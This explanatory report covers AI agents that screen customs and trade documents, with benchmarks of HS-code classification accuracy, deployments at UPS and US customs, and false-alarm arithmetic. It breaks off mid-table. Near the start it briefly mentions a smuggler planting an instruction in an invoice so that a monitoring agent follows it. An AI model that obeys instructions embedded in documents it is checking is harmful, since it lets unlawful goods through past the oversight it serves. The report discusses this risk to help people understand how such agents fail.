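# How AI Agents That Check Trade and Customs Documents for Violations Can Fail

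## What do AI agents check in trade documents, and who uses them?

Governments rely on the paperwork that accompanies goods across borders to collect duties and enforce trade bans. Customs officers and compliance staff at carriers, banks and customs brokers (firms that file customs paperwork for importers) have long checked these documents by hand and with conventional software. Some now give part of the job to software agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems, called monitoring agents, read trade documents, use tools such as web searches and company databases, and flag, clear or hold a shipment or a party.

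These agents can make ordinary errors, such as misreading a price or choosing the wrong product code. They can also fail in ways that come with language models, such as following an instruction that a smuggler has typed into an invoice. Either kind of failure may stop lawful goods or let unlawful ones through. Researchers have measured little of this on real customs files, so much of the evidence comes from research on hiring, contract review, banking and benefit fraud, and only partly applies to customs.

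### The documents and the violations

| Document | Who writes it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The carrier | The cargo aboard a ship, aircraft or vehicle |
| Customs declaration | The importer or exporter, often through a broker | The formal statement of what the goods are, their value, their origin and the parties involved |
| Commercial invoice | The seller | The goods sold, the price and the terms of sale |
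| Packing list | The seller or shipper | The contents, count and weight of each package |
| Certificate of origin | The exporter, a chamber of commerce or a public authority | The country of manufacture |
| Corporate registry filing | The company, for the state that registers it | Directors, address, founding date and sometimes owners |

Several of the violations a checker looks for are ways of paying too little duty. One is declaring the wrong HS code. This code classifies a product under the Harmonized System, an international catalogue of goods; countries share the first six digits and add more of their own. The code helps set the duty rate, so a wrong one can save an importer money, though honest importers get codes wrong too. Another violation is undervaluation, which lowers the duty because duty is usually a percentage of the declared value.

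When tariffs differ by country, traders can save money by declaring a false origin. They usually do this through illegal transshipment, routing goods from a high-tariff country through a low-tariff one and declaring the second country as the origin. The White House report *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) made this practice the target of a new American enforcement drive. Curtis's article *Trump admin deploys AI to crack down on China-linked tariff dodging* cites an estimate from the report, made by the supply-chain software firm Exiger, that about $75 billion of goods were illegally transshipped between February 2025 and February 2026, with $19 billion to $34 billion in lost tariffs. Curtis also noted that nobody can say how much of the shift in trade behind such figures is illicit, since many factories really have moved out of China. In every file, an agent that checks for false origin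 faces the same uncertainty about whether the goods were transshipped or really made in the declared country.

The duty hardly matters when a deal involves a sanctioned party or controlled goods. Sanctions law forbids the deal because of who the other party is, and export-control law forbids it unless the exporter holds a licence, because the goods have military or weapons uses.

Many checks compare one document with another. This catches careless people but is much less effective against careful ones, since one person can write the invoice, the packing list and the declaration and put the same false price on all three. That is one reason checkers turn to corporate records, which come from outside the transaction and can show patterns that no single shipment file would. Sayari, which sells such records, gives the example of an importer whose papers look clean but who shares an address with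 three other importers, all with the same owner in Hong Kong.

### One shipment, step by step

In an invented example, a company in Ohio buys 240 centrifugal pumps from a seller in Vietnam for $310 each, or $74,400 in all. Its broker runs the documents through a monitoring agent before filing the declaration. Real products differ in the order of the steps and in how much of each step a language model performs, but the work is roughly as follows.

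The agent first has to turn scans into text and sort the text into fields for seller, buyer, quantity, unit price and weight. If it reads a smudged 3 as an 8, the pumps appear to cost $810 each instead of $310, and the invoice no longer adds up. Missing a line on the second page of the packing list that describes the pumps as "fluoropolymer-lined" would be worse, because nothing would look wrong afterwards.

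The agent next matches fields across the documents. The invoice lists 240 pumps, the packing list 24 crates of ten, and the manifest 24 packages of machinery. These entries agree, but an agent that compares 240 with 24 and misses that each crate holds ten pumps will report a conflict. It can also wrongly match descriptions of different goods.

Then the agent picks an HS code. Centrifugal pumps of this sort belong under 8413.70, and parts of pumps under 8413.91. If the seller has loosely translated the name of the goods as "pump heads", the agent may choose the code for parts, which may change the duty. Researchers have tested how often language models choose the correct code.

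Screening means comparing the parties, goods and routes in a document with sanctions lists, export-control lists and risk rules. One of the seller's directors shares a common name with a sanctioned person, so an agent that matches on the name alone will report a hit. If the director is the sanctioned person but spells the name differently in Latin letters, the agent may find nothing. Export-control lists include some corrosion-resistant pumps because makers of chemical weapons need them, and a feature such as a fluoropolymer lining can put a pump on the list. The HS code doesn't show whether a pump is lined, because lined and unlined pumps share the same code. If the agent lost the line describing the lining during extraction, the screening step will run without any fault and return the wrong answer.

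The agent now searches outside the file. It finds in a company registry that the seller was formed five months ago and shares an address with two other exporters. The seller's website shows photographs of a factory. At this step the agent can use the records of a different company with a similar name by mistake, or trust a website that the seller put up last week.

In the last step, the model combines its findings into a risk judgement, usually with a short written explanation, and the shipment is cleared, flagged or held. Clearing a shipment lets it proceed, flagging marks it for a person to examine, and a hold stops it until someone resolves the flag. The agent may give too much or too little weight to how new the seller is, and a fluent explanation can make a judgement look better supported than it is. Who acts on the result depends on the design. An article from eTrade for all, a partnership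 that promotes digital trade in developing countries, describes agents that would prepare a file for an officer's approval, "or approve it autonomously if so designed".

The papers for this shipment could be identical whether the pumps were made in Vietnam or made in China and relabeled in Vietnam, so the papers alone can't show whether the agent was right. If the seller is a new but real Vietnamese factory and everything else is in order, the shipment is lawful, and flagging it is a false positive, or false alarm. If someone relabeled Chinese pumps in Vietnam, clearing them is a false negative, or miss.

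Precision and recall measure how well an agent does over many shipments. For example, the file for the pumps might be in a batch of 1,000, of which 50 contain a violation (a base rate of 5%). The agent flags 80 files, and 40 of those actually contain a violation.

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations: 40 out of 80, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of real violations that the agent flagged: 40 out of 50, or 80%.

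The batch therefore has 40 false positives and 10 false negatives. Neither precision nor recall means much alone. An agent that flagged all 1,000 files would have perfect recall but only 5% precision. If it flagged only one file, the most blatant fraud, it would have perfect precision but only 2% recall.

### What is new about the language-model agents

Customs computers scored risk long before language models existed, and much of what officials and vendors now call AI is still this older kind. *The Intelligent Border* (Retelski, 2026) describes the rule-based version, in which software computes a score for each shipment and flags those above a threshold. Engineers have to rewrite the code whenever policy changes. Machine-learning systems instead find patterns in past cases. Retelski says they detect more but still depend on rules that people set and must update.

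He is head of global sales at Webb Fontaine, which sells customs software, so he has an interest in making the old systems look rigid. *Why the Future of Customs is Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an article that promotes a Webb Fontaine product, makes the case for replacing them. It claims that language models can read declarations together with invoices and manifests and spot inconsistencies that "traditional algorithms miss". This is plausible, since older scoring works mostly on structured fields and can do little with free text, but a vendor's claim like this needs a detection rate to support it.

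Agents that use language models to read free text are less predictable than fixed rules. A rule that compares two numbers will make the same mistake every time, and an engineer can find it. A language model can give different answers when the same file is worded slightly differently, and the party being checked controls the wording.

### Private users

Carriers, brokers, importers and banks check documents mainly to protect themselves. A broker wants to file a correct declaration and avoid a penalty, and a bank that finances a sale does not want to pay a sanctioned company. Unlike a customs authority, they lose business when goods are delayed. A missed violation costs the public treasury first, and the carrier only if someone finds out. This is a reason to ask what a company has tuned its AI agent to do, though it does not show that private agents are lax.

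The same private system often both prepares the paperwork and checks it. Maersk, the Danish shipping group, sells one such system. *Maersk pushes AI customs checks upstream to flag tariff risks* (PortNews, 2026) reports that the version expanded in August 2026 suggests tariff codes for thousands of products at a time, accepts product photographs and technical documents as input, reviews entries before filing and supports audits afterwards. *Even AI Needs A License* (Diaz, 2026) explains that under US law, a firm without a broker's licence may let its software suggest codes no further than the sixth digit.

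Small firms seem to be well behind large ones in using AI for trade tasks. A joint survey by the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Chamber of Commerce found large gaps between the two, but it covered only 158 firms, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A small exporter may well have its papers checked by an agent without having one to check them first.

### The UPS case

The best-documented private deployment is at UPS, a parcel carrier and one of the world's largest customs brokers. The United States used to let in most packages worth $800 or less without duty and with little paperwork, under the de minimis exemption. The government ended the exemption for all countries on 29 August 2025, and UPS's daily customs entries suddenly rose about tenfold.

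In October 2025, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé gave investors figures on customs clearance, which appear in AlphaStreet's *United Parcel Service, inc (UPS) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In March, about 13,000 packages a day needed clearance, and UPS cleared 21% of them without manual intervention. In September, 112,000 a day needed clearance, and UPS cleared 90% of them that way. Staff therefore had roughly 10,300 packages a day to deal with in March and 11,200 in September, so the manual workload hardly grew while the total rose almost ninefold.

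It is less clear how much of this work language-model agents did. Tomé credited the 90% to "technology". Elsewhere in the call, she said UPS had integrated agentic AI into its brokerage to cope with the volume and that this had streamlined formal entries. Supply Chain Dive (2026) reports, from an interview with a UPS executive, that the company uses AI and machine learning to check HS codes and tariff rules. By August 2026, the headline of PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026) credited the full 90% to AI agents, which goes further than anything Tomé said. Conventional automation probably did some of the work, but UPS has given no breakdown.

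The 90% figure is the share of packages that no employee had to touch, not the share handled correctly. It includes packages with the wrong HS code or a false origin, and a system that approved every package without checking it would reach 100%. To learn the error rate, UPS or the customs authority would have to have experts recheck a random sample of the cleared packages. Tomé gave investors no error rate. Some of the rise since March may also come from a change in the packages rather than the software, because the September packages included many cheap parcels that would have needed no such clearance in March.

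Tomé said the remaining 10% lacked the information needed for clearance, so by UPS's account they were not suspected violations either. When postal services such as Royal Mail and Deutsche Post stopped shipping to the United States, private senders who knew nothing of customs rules turned to UPS, and much of the trouble involved food that families had sent to relatives. One therefore cannot calculate the agent's precision by counting these packages as its flags.

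Some of the packages never arrived. In *UPS may begin disposing of imported packages over customs issues*, UPS told Fox Business that it had made contact more than three times per package to get missing details. If that failed, the sender could pay for the return, and if the customer did not respond, UPS could dispose of the goods. *How tariffs have made clearing goods for customs a headache for UPS* describes customers whose experience does not fit this account well. Seth Poston, who makes archery quivers in Kentucky partly from foreign components, had prepaid the tariffs on four packages, but they were stuck at the UPS hub in Louisville from mid-September because the product contained aluminium. UPS asked him for an anti-dumping form, which he says he filled in immediately. His account representative then received notice that three of the four packages were being destroyed. They were worth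 about $6,000. Suzanne Kindler, who sells painted wooden ornaments from Germany, said that UPS wanted a pesticide form she could never get a copy of.

None of this reporting attributes the disposals to an AI agent, and it would be wrong to do so. UPS blamed missing or incomplete information. Poston's form may have been lost in an inbox, in a database or on somebody's desk. Brian Dykes, the chief financial officer, told Hurt that UPS was by then automatically clearing 97% of air packages and 93% of ground packages, but that thousands a day still needed follow-up. Poston's case shows that even when the clearance rate is high, people whose packages aren't cleared can be severely harmed and may have trouble finding out what went wrong.

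### Public authorities

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has an obvious motive to automate. PolicyRisk's *Customs Seeks Feedback on Import Entry Summary Revisions* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of about 23.1 million electronic formal entry summaries a year, and an entry summary is only one of the forms it receives. CBP uses AI, but little in its published descriptions matches a monitoring agent. ITIF's *CBP Should Use AI To Manage Post-De Minimis Inspection Surge* (2025) quotes the agency's AI inventory on a machine-learning model that assesses the risk of inbound cargo, the older kind of scoring. The 2025 edition of the DHS *AI Use Case Inventory*, from CBP's parent department, lists a deployed tool that searches open sources and social media for signs of immigration or customs violations. An officer must verify what the tool finds, and CBP says it does not act on the output alone.

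CBP also has a language-model chatbot for its staff, chatCBP. A spokesperson told FedScoop that it summarises documents, extracts information from them and analyses several files at once. It is an assistant rather than a screening system, but unless internal rules forbid it, an officer could load an invoice and a packing list and ask for the discrepancies. chatCBP would then be doing the first two steps of the pump example.

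The White House report outlines an AI-enabled "Detective Border", the American project closest to a full monitoring agent. As Curtis describes it, the system would compare shipment data with routing histories, confirm production capacity and ownership, and analyse X-ray images for mismatches between declared and actual contents. It is not yet in operation; in early September 2026, Cooley's *White House Targets Trade Fraud With AI* (2026) described CBP as still developing it.

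CBP also buys help from private companies. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement* reports that CBP has worked since 2023 with Altana, a supply-chain data company, to find goods linked to forced labour, and has a two-year partnership with Tru Identity, whose compliance software importers also use. A Maersk consultant quoted in the article finds it reassuring that importers and customs would be "on the same sheet of music". That would help importers avoid surprises, but if both sides rely on the same data and the data are wrong, they will agree with each other and nobody will notice the error.

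The clearest example of a live system outside the United States is DIRVA, which Lithuanian customs uses to analyse X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons. WTO's *Smarter Screening*, a case study of Lithuanian customs, describes how DIRVA relies mainly on deep learning (pattern recognition trained on many examples) and does not depend on a language model. Lithuania takes around 1,000 such images a day when all its border posts are open, and analysts have up to 30 minutes to check a train of about 60 wagons. DIRVA rejects unusable images, reads the wagon number, matches the wagon with its customs declaration, and gives each scan a risk score with a box around anything suspicious. An analyst always decides whether to inspect. Before DIRVA, staff matched wagons with declarations by hand, and a mix-up could send inspectors to the wrong wagon and let the risky one through. Software can make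 the same error, so this risk also applies to agents that check documents.

In July 2026 WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported that Dubai Customs was piloting two systems: OCTA, which uses natural-language understanding for internal knowledge and recommendations, and another that analyses cargo data before arrival. Benin is the best candidate for live document reading by a customs authority. In an Arabic-language report of January 2026, WAM quotes Webb Fontaine's chief executive as saying that the company has deployed a customs system there that extracts data from PDF files and uses AI to classify goods, and that Costa Rica and the Emirates will follow. This is the vendor's own claim, and "AI" may not mean a language model. In El Salvador, customs works with CargoSeer. In Simply Trade's *Think Customs Is Still Randomly Checking Cargo?*, CargoSeer's co-founder explains that its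 software began with X-ray images and now also takes in trade documents, and he presents it as decision support for operators.

On the public evidence, private companies are the main users of language-model agents in this field, while customs authorities mostly have older models, assistants for staff, and pilots. MIC's *AI-assisted trade in 2026*, a software vendor's summary of a World Customs Organization report, says customs administrations are moving past pilots and building AI into risk assessment, cargo inspection and document analysis. A report from the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) is more cautious. It lists assistants that search rulings or summarise a trader's history as practical applications, but describes coordinated agents as "further ahead". The two accounts can both be right if "AI" in the vendor's summary mostly means risk scores and image analysis.

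That evidence has gaps, and US senators have found them too. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Probe How CBP Is Using AI for Trade Mission*, a group of senators asked US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to disclose how it uses AI to screen cargo and to find errors or fraud in customs entries, how it tests and audits those tools, and whether it tells the people affected.

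## How accurately can language models read and classify traded goods?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, the best systems chose the right six-digit HS code for roughly 58% to 64% of products when the goods were varied or difficult. On easy products with complete descriptions, one system reached 90%. The full ten-digit code that American importers declare is harder to choose, and no system in those tests got it right for as many as half of the products. The tests differ in who decided the right answer and in how much the product descriptions revealed about it, so their scores are only loosely comparable.

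### Why classification is hard

The Harmonized System is a tree of codes, with 96 chapters at two digits, 1,228 headings at four and 5,612 subheadings at six (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*). The pumps in the example above fall under chapter 84 (machinery), heading 84.13 (pumps for liquids) and subheading 8413.70 (other centrifugal pumps). Choosing the wrong chapter makes the heading and subheading wrong too.

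Whoever picks a code has to apply six General Rules of Interpretation, in order:

1. Go by the wording of the headings and by the legal notes to each section and chapter.
2. Treat an unfinished or unassembled article as the finished one if it already has its essential character, like a bicycle without wheels. Read a heading for a material as covering mixtures of that material too.
3. If several headings still fit, take the most specific. If that doesn't settle it, go by the material or component that gives the goods their essential character, and failing that take the heading that comes last in the numbering.
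4. If no heading fits, use the heading for the most similar goods.
5. Classify ordinary packing and fitted cases with the goods they hold.
6. Repeat the process among the subheadings of the chosen heading.

The legal notes can exclude goods that a heading seems to cover. A rubber sealing ring for the Ohio company's pumps belongs with rubber goods in chapter 40, even though it looks like a pump part of 8413.91, because a note to the machinery section excludes articles of soft vulcanised rubber. A model given only the headings can easily miss this.

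Goods descriptions often leave out the fact that determines the code. *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (Wang, Tan and Chen, 2026) gives the example of two hot-rolled stainless steel plates that differ mainly in thickness. The 12 mm plate belongs under 7219.21 and the 6 mm plate under 7219.22. If the invoice lists only "stainless steel plate", nobody can tell which code is right. A human broker would ask the importer, but an agent that has to produce a code will guess, and its guess will look the same as an answer based on sufficient information.

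### One product, rule by rule

In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) work through a real online listing for a phone screen protector. The seller describes it as hydrogel film for all phones, made of TPU, a plastic.

A search of the tariff turns up phone parts under heading 85.17, but a phone is complete without a screen protector. That leaves three headings for plastics:

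- 39.19 covers self-adhesive plates, sheets, film and other flat shapes.
- 39.20 covers other plates, sheets and film.
- 39.26 covers other articles of plastics.

The self-adhesive plastic film belongs in heading 39.19, but a model that has correctly identified the material may stop there and choose 39.26. Heading 39.26 is a leftover category for goods that no other heading names, while 39.19 names self-adhesive film, and rule 3 gives priority to the more specific heading. Rule 6 then governs the choice between 3919.10, for rolls up to 20 cm wide, and 3919.90, for everything else in the heading. The film comes in separate pieces, so it falls under 3919.90.

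Even this result depends on the assumption that the product has an adhesive, which the quoted description doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues' system inferred the adhesive from the kind of product. The inference is sensible, but heading 39.19 wouldn't apply without an adhesive.

### Tests on customs rulings

An American importer who is unsure of a product's code can ask CBP for a ruling, a letter that sets the code. CBP publishes these rulings in a database called CROSS. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, collected 18,731 of them, set aside 200 for testing, and trained Meta's open model LLaMA-3.3-70B on most of the rest to produce a model also named ATLAS. They counted a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit matched the ruling, and they scored the first six digits separately. The results date from September 2025.

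| Model | Ten digits correct | Six digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 40% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 25% | 55.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro-Thinking | 13.5% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B before training | 2.1% | 20.7% |

By these figures, ATLAS beat GPT-5-Thinking by 15 points at ten digits and Gemini-2.5-Pro-Thinking by 26.5, though the paper's abstract gives the second lead as 27.5. With only 200 rulings, chance could move a score of 40% by about seven points either way. The 15-point lead is probably real, but the lead over GPT-5-Thinking at six digits is only four rulings and means very little. Training on American rulings seems mainly to have taught the model the American part of the code.

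The product descriptions may also be unrealistic. Yuvraj and Devarakonda had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, write them from the rulings, and it was shown the correct code. A ruling usually spells out the features that decided the case, so the descriptions may include those features even where an ordinary invoice would leave them out. That would make the test easier than real work. However, the products themselves are probably harder to classify, since importers seldom ask for a ruling on something obvious.

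*Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (Judy, 2024), an older test of commercial tools, found that accuracy varied widely between them. Judy compared four services on 103 products drawn from 100 rulings. Tarifflo got about 89% of the ten-digit codes right, Avalara 80% and Zonos 44%. A prototype from the World Customs Organization got 13% right at six digits, the only level it offers. Avalara's answers came from licensed professionals with AI assistance and took days to weeks, so its score is weak evidence of how accurate software is.

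Judy's contact address is at Tarifflo, whose tool did best in the test. The tool may also have been able to look up some of the answers, because it cites customs rulings to support its classifications and the test questions came from published rulings. Judy doesn't report checking for this. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool would classify a product that CBP has never ruled on.

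### A test on online listings

*HSCODECOMP* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, avoids that problem by using products from an online marketplace. 26 experts labelled 632 products with ten-digit American codes. Two experts labelled each product independently, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The listings keep their original clutter, such as marketing words in the title and attributes that contradict each other.

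The study appeared in July 2026, but it tested models from 2025. The table compares GPT-5 answering from memory with GPT-5 inside SmolAgents, an agent framework that let it search the web, the tariff and past rulings. In both setups, the model had the product photographs.

| System | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 8 digits | 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 82.1% | 70.9% | 60.0% | 41.5% | 29.3% |
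| GPT-5 with SmolAgents | 82.1% | 72.1% | 62.4% | 52.4% | 46.8% |

The tools raised accuracy by more than 17 points at ten digits but only about two at six. They helped most with the national digits, which change often and which a model can look up. They didn't improve the choice of chapter, which was wrong for almost one product in five, because choosing a chapter means deciding what the product is, and a search engine doesn't settle that.

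Lan and colleagues report that human experts reach 95% accuracy when assigning ten-digit codes. They don't explain in the main text how they measured this, and since experts also wrote the answer key, the figure may partly measure how often experts with the same training agree.

Two obvious ways to reduce the agent's errors did not work. Running it up to 16 times and taking the most common answer barely changed its accuracy, which suggests that the agent tends to repeat its mistakes. Asking a version without photographs to review its own work changed its accuracy from 42.7% to 42.6%. Asking the same agent twice is therefore unlikely to catch many classification errors.

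The wrong codes are also hard to spot. An earlier version of the study, *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), found that agents rarely invented codes. Most of their wrong answers were real, current codes for other products, so checking only that a code exists would not catch them.

Small models without tools invent codes. On cargo descriptions from a working container terminal, the best small model that Kim and colleagues tried without special training got 31% of six-digit codes right, and the average was about 14%. They then blocked impossible digits as the model wrote, so that after "39", for instance, it could only choose digits that continue an existing code. Together with training on the tariff's hierarchy, this raised the average to 64% in August 2026. The reference codes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 64% measures agreement with Gemini, and a mistake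 shared by both models would count as correct.

### Making the model follow the rules

The 2026 workflow of Zhang and colleagues, who include staff of China's customs administration, takes most of the planning away from the model. Engineers fixed the order of work in advance, and the model performs one narrow task at a time:

1. It extracts the material, form, function and intended use from the description.
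2. It searches the tariff by keyword and by meaning and collects about 40 possible headings.
3. It compares the product with the wording of those headings and keeps about ten.
4. It loads the legal notes that apply to those ten, drops headings that the notes exclude, and keeps three.
5. It moves down to the six-digit subheadings and applies rule 6.
6. It returns three ranked codes with arguments for and against each, and quotes the notes it relied on.

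The fourth step is meant to keep the phone film from being wrongly classified under heading 39.26. In May 2026, the workflow, using the model Qwen3.6-plus, got 64.2% of six-digit codes right on HSCodeComp. Its three suggestions included the correct code 78.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model prompted directly does worse because it answers one question, usually about the material, and ignores the rules that rank that question against others. It also lacks the relevant notes, and asking it to reason for longer doesn't supply them. This explains the phone film case convincingly. However, they didn't run Qwen3.6-plus without the workflow, so we can't tell how much the workflow added. GPT-5 alone had already scored 60% on the same products.

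Wang and colleagues provided better evidence in July 2026 by testing the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, on the same goods with different methods. Their system arranges the tariff as a tree, and the model chooses one branch at a time, with the relevant notes and exclusions attached to each choice. They wrote 370 easy product descriptions and 370 difficult ones, in which the right code depended on a detail such as the alloy or thickness.

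| Method | Easy goods | Difficult goods |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.3% | 17.9% |
| Searching the whole tariff for relevant passages | 72.8% | 31.4% |
| Descending the tariff branch by branch | 90.4% | 58.3% |

The method clearly mattered here, though the gain may be smaller for a model that remembers the tariff better than DeepSeek V3.2 does. Rules also seem to work better when software enforces them than when they are pasted into the instructions. In tests by Lan and colleagues, adding the experts' written decision rules to the agent's instructions lowered its accuracy from 46.8% to 43.8%, although removing the tariff text itself lowered it to 36.7%.

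Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on 270 items from an export-control list, which matters for goods like the lined pump. DeepSeek was right only 3.2% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 78.6% when it worked down the list branch by branch and 78% when it used ordinary search. An agent using this model would be nearly useless for screening controlled goods without access to the list.

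Qwen3.6-plus came out in 2026, but the scores for ATLAS, GPT-5 and DeepSeek are for models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may understate what an agent could do now. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, by the policy research group IAPS, describes a trial of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on classification for export licensing. IAPS asked example questions and looked for patterns in the answers, so the trial doesn't provide an accuracy rate.

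### What counts as the correct code?

HSCodeComp's answer for the phone film is 3926.90, the mistake that the careful derivation was meant to avoid. The benchmark therefore counts the derivation's answer, 3919.90, as an error.

Zhang and colleagues found many such cases when they reviewed all 226 products for which their workflow and the benchmark gave different codes at the six-digit level. A different language model judged each case first, and a human expert with customs training then confirmed or overruled its judgment. They concluded that the tariff rules supported the workflow's code in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34. In 83 cases professionals could reasonably disagree, and in 13 the description or the label was faulty.

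Some of the labels in HSCodeComp look clearly wrong. A pair of denim jeans has a code for knitted trousers, although denim is woven. Nike running shoes have a catch-all code, even though another subheading names training shoes. Lan and colleagues had another expert relabel a tenth of the products, and that expert disagreed with the original label on only 2% of them. But an expert who follows the same procedure may well repeat the same mistakes.

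Zhang and colleagues put their corrected accuracy at 85.8%, or 96.2% if defensible answers also count. Their own case counts give lower figures, 81.5% and 94.6%. Even these are probably too high, because the review covered only cases where the workflow and the benchmark disagreed. If both gave the same wrong code, it still counted as correct, so the review could only raise the score. The true figure is probably above 64.2%, but the audit doesn't show by how much.

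For an importer, the correct code is the one that the importing country's customs authority, or a court, will accept. This isn't always the code that best fits the text of the rules, and countries can classify the same product differently even within the six digits they share. Zhang and colleagues mention HDMI cables, which some administrations treat as coaxial cable and others as ordinary conductors with connectors. Authorities also reverse their decisions, and CROSS includes rulings that CBP has since revoked.

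In one case from the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper, an agent classified decorative PVC stickers as printed pictures and cited four American rulings on similar stickers. The benchmark counts this as wrong and gives a code for self-adhesive plastic in rolls, although the listing is for packs of 10, 30 or 60 stickers. If the agent reported the rulings accurately, CBP would probably agree with its classification.

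A monitoring agent therefore cannot assume that a declared code is wrong just because it differs from its own. The agent may be wrong, or both codes may be defensible, so flagging every difference will raise many false alarms. Accepting any declared code among the agent's top three would wrongly flag fewer honest importers, but it would also miss importers who deliberately chose a neighbouring code with a lower duty.

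### Are routine goods easier?

Routine goods are very likely easier to classify, and most of these tests contain few of them. Rulings tend to concern goods whose classification is in doubt. Lan and colleagues removed listings that shared both a category and a code with one already in the set, so that common products wouldn't dominate. A broker may file for the same pump every month and can reuse a code that someone has already checked.

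The method tested by Wang and colleagues scored 90.4% on easy descriptions and 58.3% on hard ones, which gives some idea of how much difficulty affects accuracy. But they wrote the easy descriptions from the tariff text and revised or removed any that lacked a decisive fact, so the test excluded descriptions like "spare parts, 3 boxes". The 90.4% score therefore applies to complete descriptions, and the method may do worse on real invoices for routine goods.

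A test on real company records gave lower figures. Nath, Wadhwa and Perez (2025), in *Domain-Adaptive Small Language Models for Structured Tax Code Prediction*, trained small models on about 100,000 descriptions of goods and services from Dell and tested them on 16,000 records that experts had checked. The models predicted Indian tax codes, which build on the HS, so the task was similar to customs classification but not identical. The best model had a precision of 70% and a recall of 61% on complete codes. These averages weight rare and common codes equally, so the share of all records with the right code may have been higher. The model was also very small by current standards, so the result mainly shows that a company's everyday records don't guarantee high accuracy.

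An operator would most like to know whether the agent can tell easy cases from hard ones. An agent with 64% accuracy could be quite useful if it reliably passed the doubtful products to a person. Wang and colleagues' system can mark an answer as low-confidence, but they left evaluating that feature for later work.

### Reading the documents

The classification tests all used typed text, but monitoring agents often have to read scans. None of these studies measured how often an agent misreads a scan, and an operator can't infer that rate from a classification score. To estimate it, the operator would have to compare a sample of the agent's extracted fields with the original documents.

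When a model reads a scanned document, the main risk is that it misreads single characters, like the smudged 3 in the pump invoice. Checking the invoice's arithmetic catches some of these errors, but not a wrong letter in a director's name.

An agent can also read every character in a table correctly and still misinterpret the table's structure. It may take the net weight from the gross weight column, or count a description that runs over two lines as two products. When a table continues on another page without its column headings, the agent has to work out what each number means.

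When documents are in different languages, even a legible number can be ambiguous. In German usage "1.250 kg" means 1,250 kilograms, but an American reader would read it as 1.25 kilograms. Product names are a worse problem because a loose translation can change the classification code, as with the "pump heads" earlier. If the agent translates before it classifies, the classification step may never receive the original word.

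The original text can also contradict itself. HSCodeComp includes disposable gloves described as nitrile, a rubber, in the title and as PVC, a plastic, in the material field. An agent relied on the title and chose a code for rubber gloves, but the benchmark classifies them as plastic. Yang and colleagues call this a lack of domain knowledge, because a specific material field is more reliable than a marketing title. That is a fair rule of thumb, but someone would have to examine the gloves to be sure. A good checker would report the contradiction, but it would get no credit for doing so on a test that accepts only one code.

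Photographs sometimes improve classification. With GPT-5, they raised the SmolAgents score on ten-digit codes from 42.7% to 46.8% because they showed materials and surfaces that the text left out. They made no difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How small errors add up

A high accuracy for each field can still leave many documents with a mistake. Suppose that an agent extracts 20 fields from an invoice and reads each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

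0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If an agent reads each field with 98% accuracy and errors are independent, about a third of invoices with 20 fields will contain at least one wrong field. If a file holds three such documents, only about 30% of files will be free of errors. To get 98% of invoices completely right, the agent would need about 99.9% accuracy on each field.

By the same calculation, an agent that classifies each product correctly 90% of the time would get every code right on about 35% of invoices with ten different products.

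Real errors are rarely independent. A bad scan may cause errors in six fields of one invoice and none in the next. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer documents, with more errors in each. If errors are not assumed to be independent, an accuracy of 98% per field is consistent with anywhere from 60% to 98% of 20-field invoices being fully correct. The share is 60% if no invoice has more than one error, and 98% if all the errors fall on the same 2% of invoices.

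Errors also matter more in some fields than in others. If the agent drops "fluoropolymer-lined" from a product description, controlled goods can be exported without a licence, whereas a misspelt street name may be harmless. Operators checking the agent's reading should therefore measure accuracy separately for each field that decides the code, the duty or the screening result, because average accuracy over all fields could be excellent even if the agent regularly misses one of these.

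## Why can false alarms outnumber real violations?

When nearly all declarations are lawful, an agent that wrongly flags only a small share of them can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. In the earlier batch of 1,000 files, one file in 20 contained a violation, and half of the agent's 80 flags were correct. If only one file in 100 contained a violation, about one flag in six would be correct, even with the same error rates.

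### From base rate to precision

Precision depends on the base rate (b), the recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f). The false-positive rate is the share of lawful declarations that the agent flags, which people easily confuse with the share of flags that are false. A false-positive rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of the agent's flags are right.

Out of all declarations, the share that are violations and get a flag is b × r. The share that are lawful and get a flag is (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

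precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an agent checks one million declarations, 1% of which contain a violation. It has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. These numbers are illustrative.

- 10,000 declarations contain a violation, and the agent flags 9,000 of them.
- 990,000 declarations are lawful, and the agent flags 49,500 of them.
- Precision is 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%.

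If the agent caught every violation, its precision would rise only to about 17%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more. The table shows the effect of cutting that rate to 0.4%, a 92% reduction taken from the sanctions-screening study described below. It also shows the same agent with a base rate of 0.1%.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
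| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
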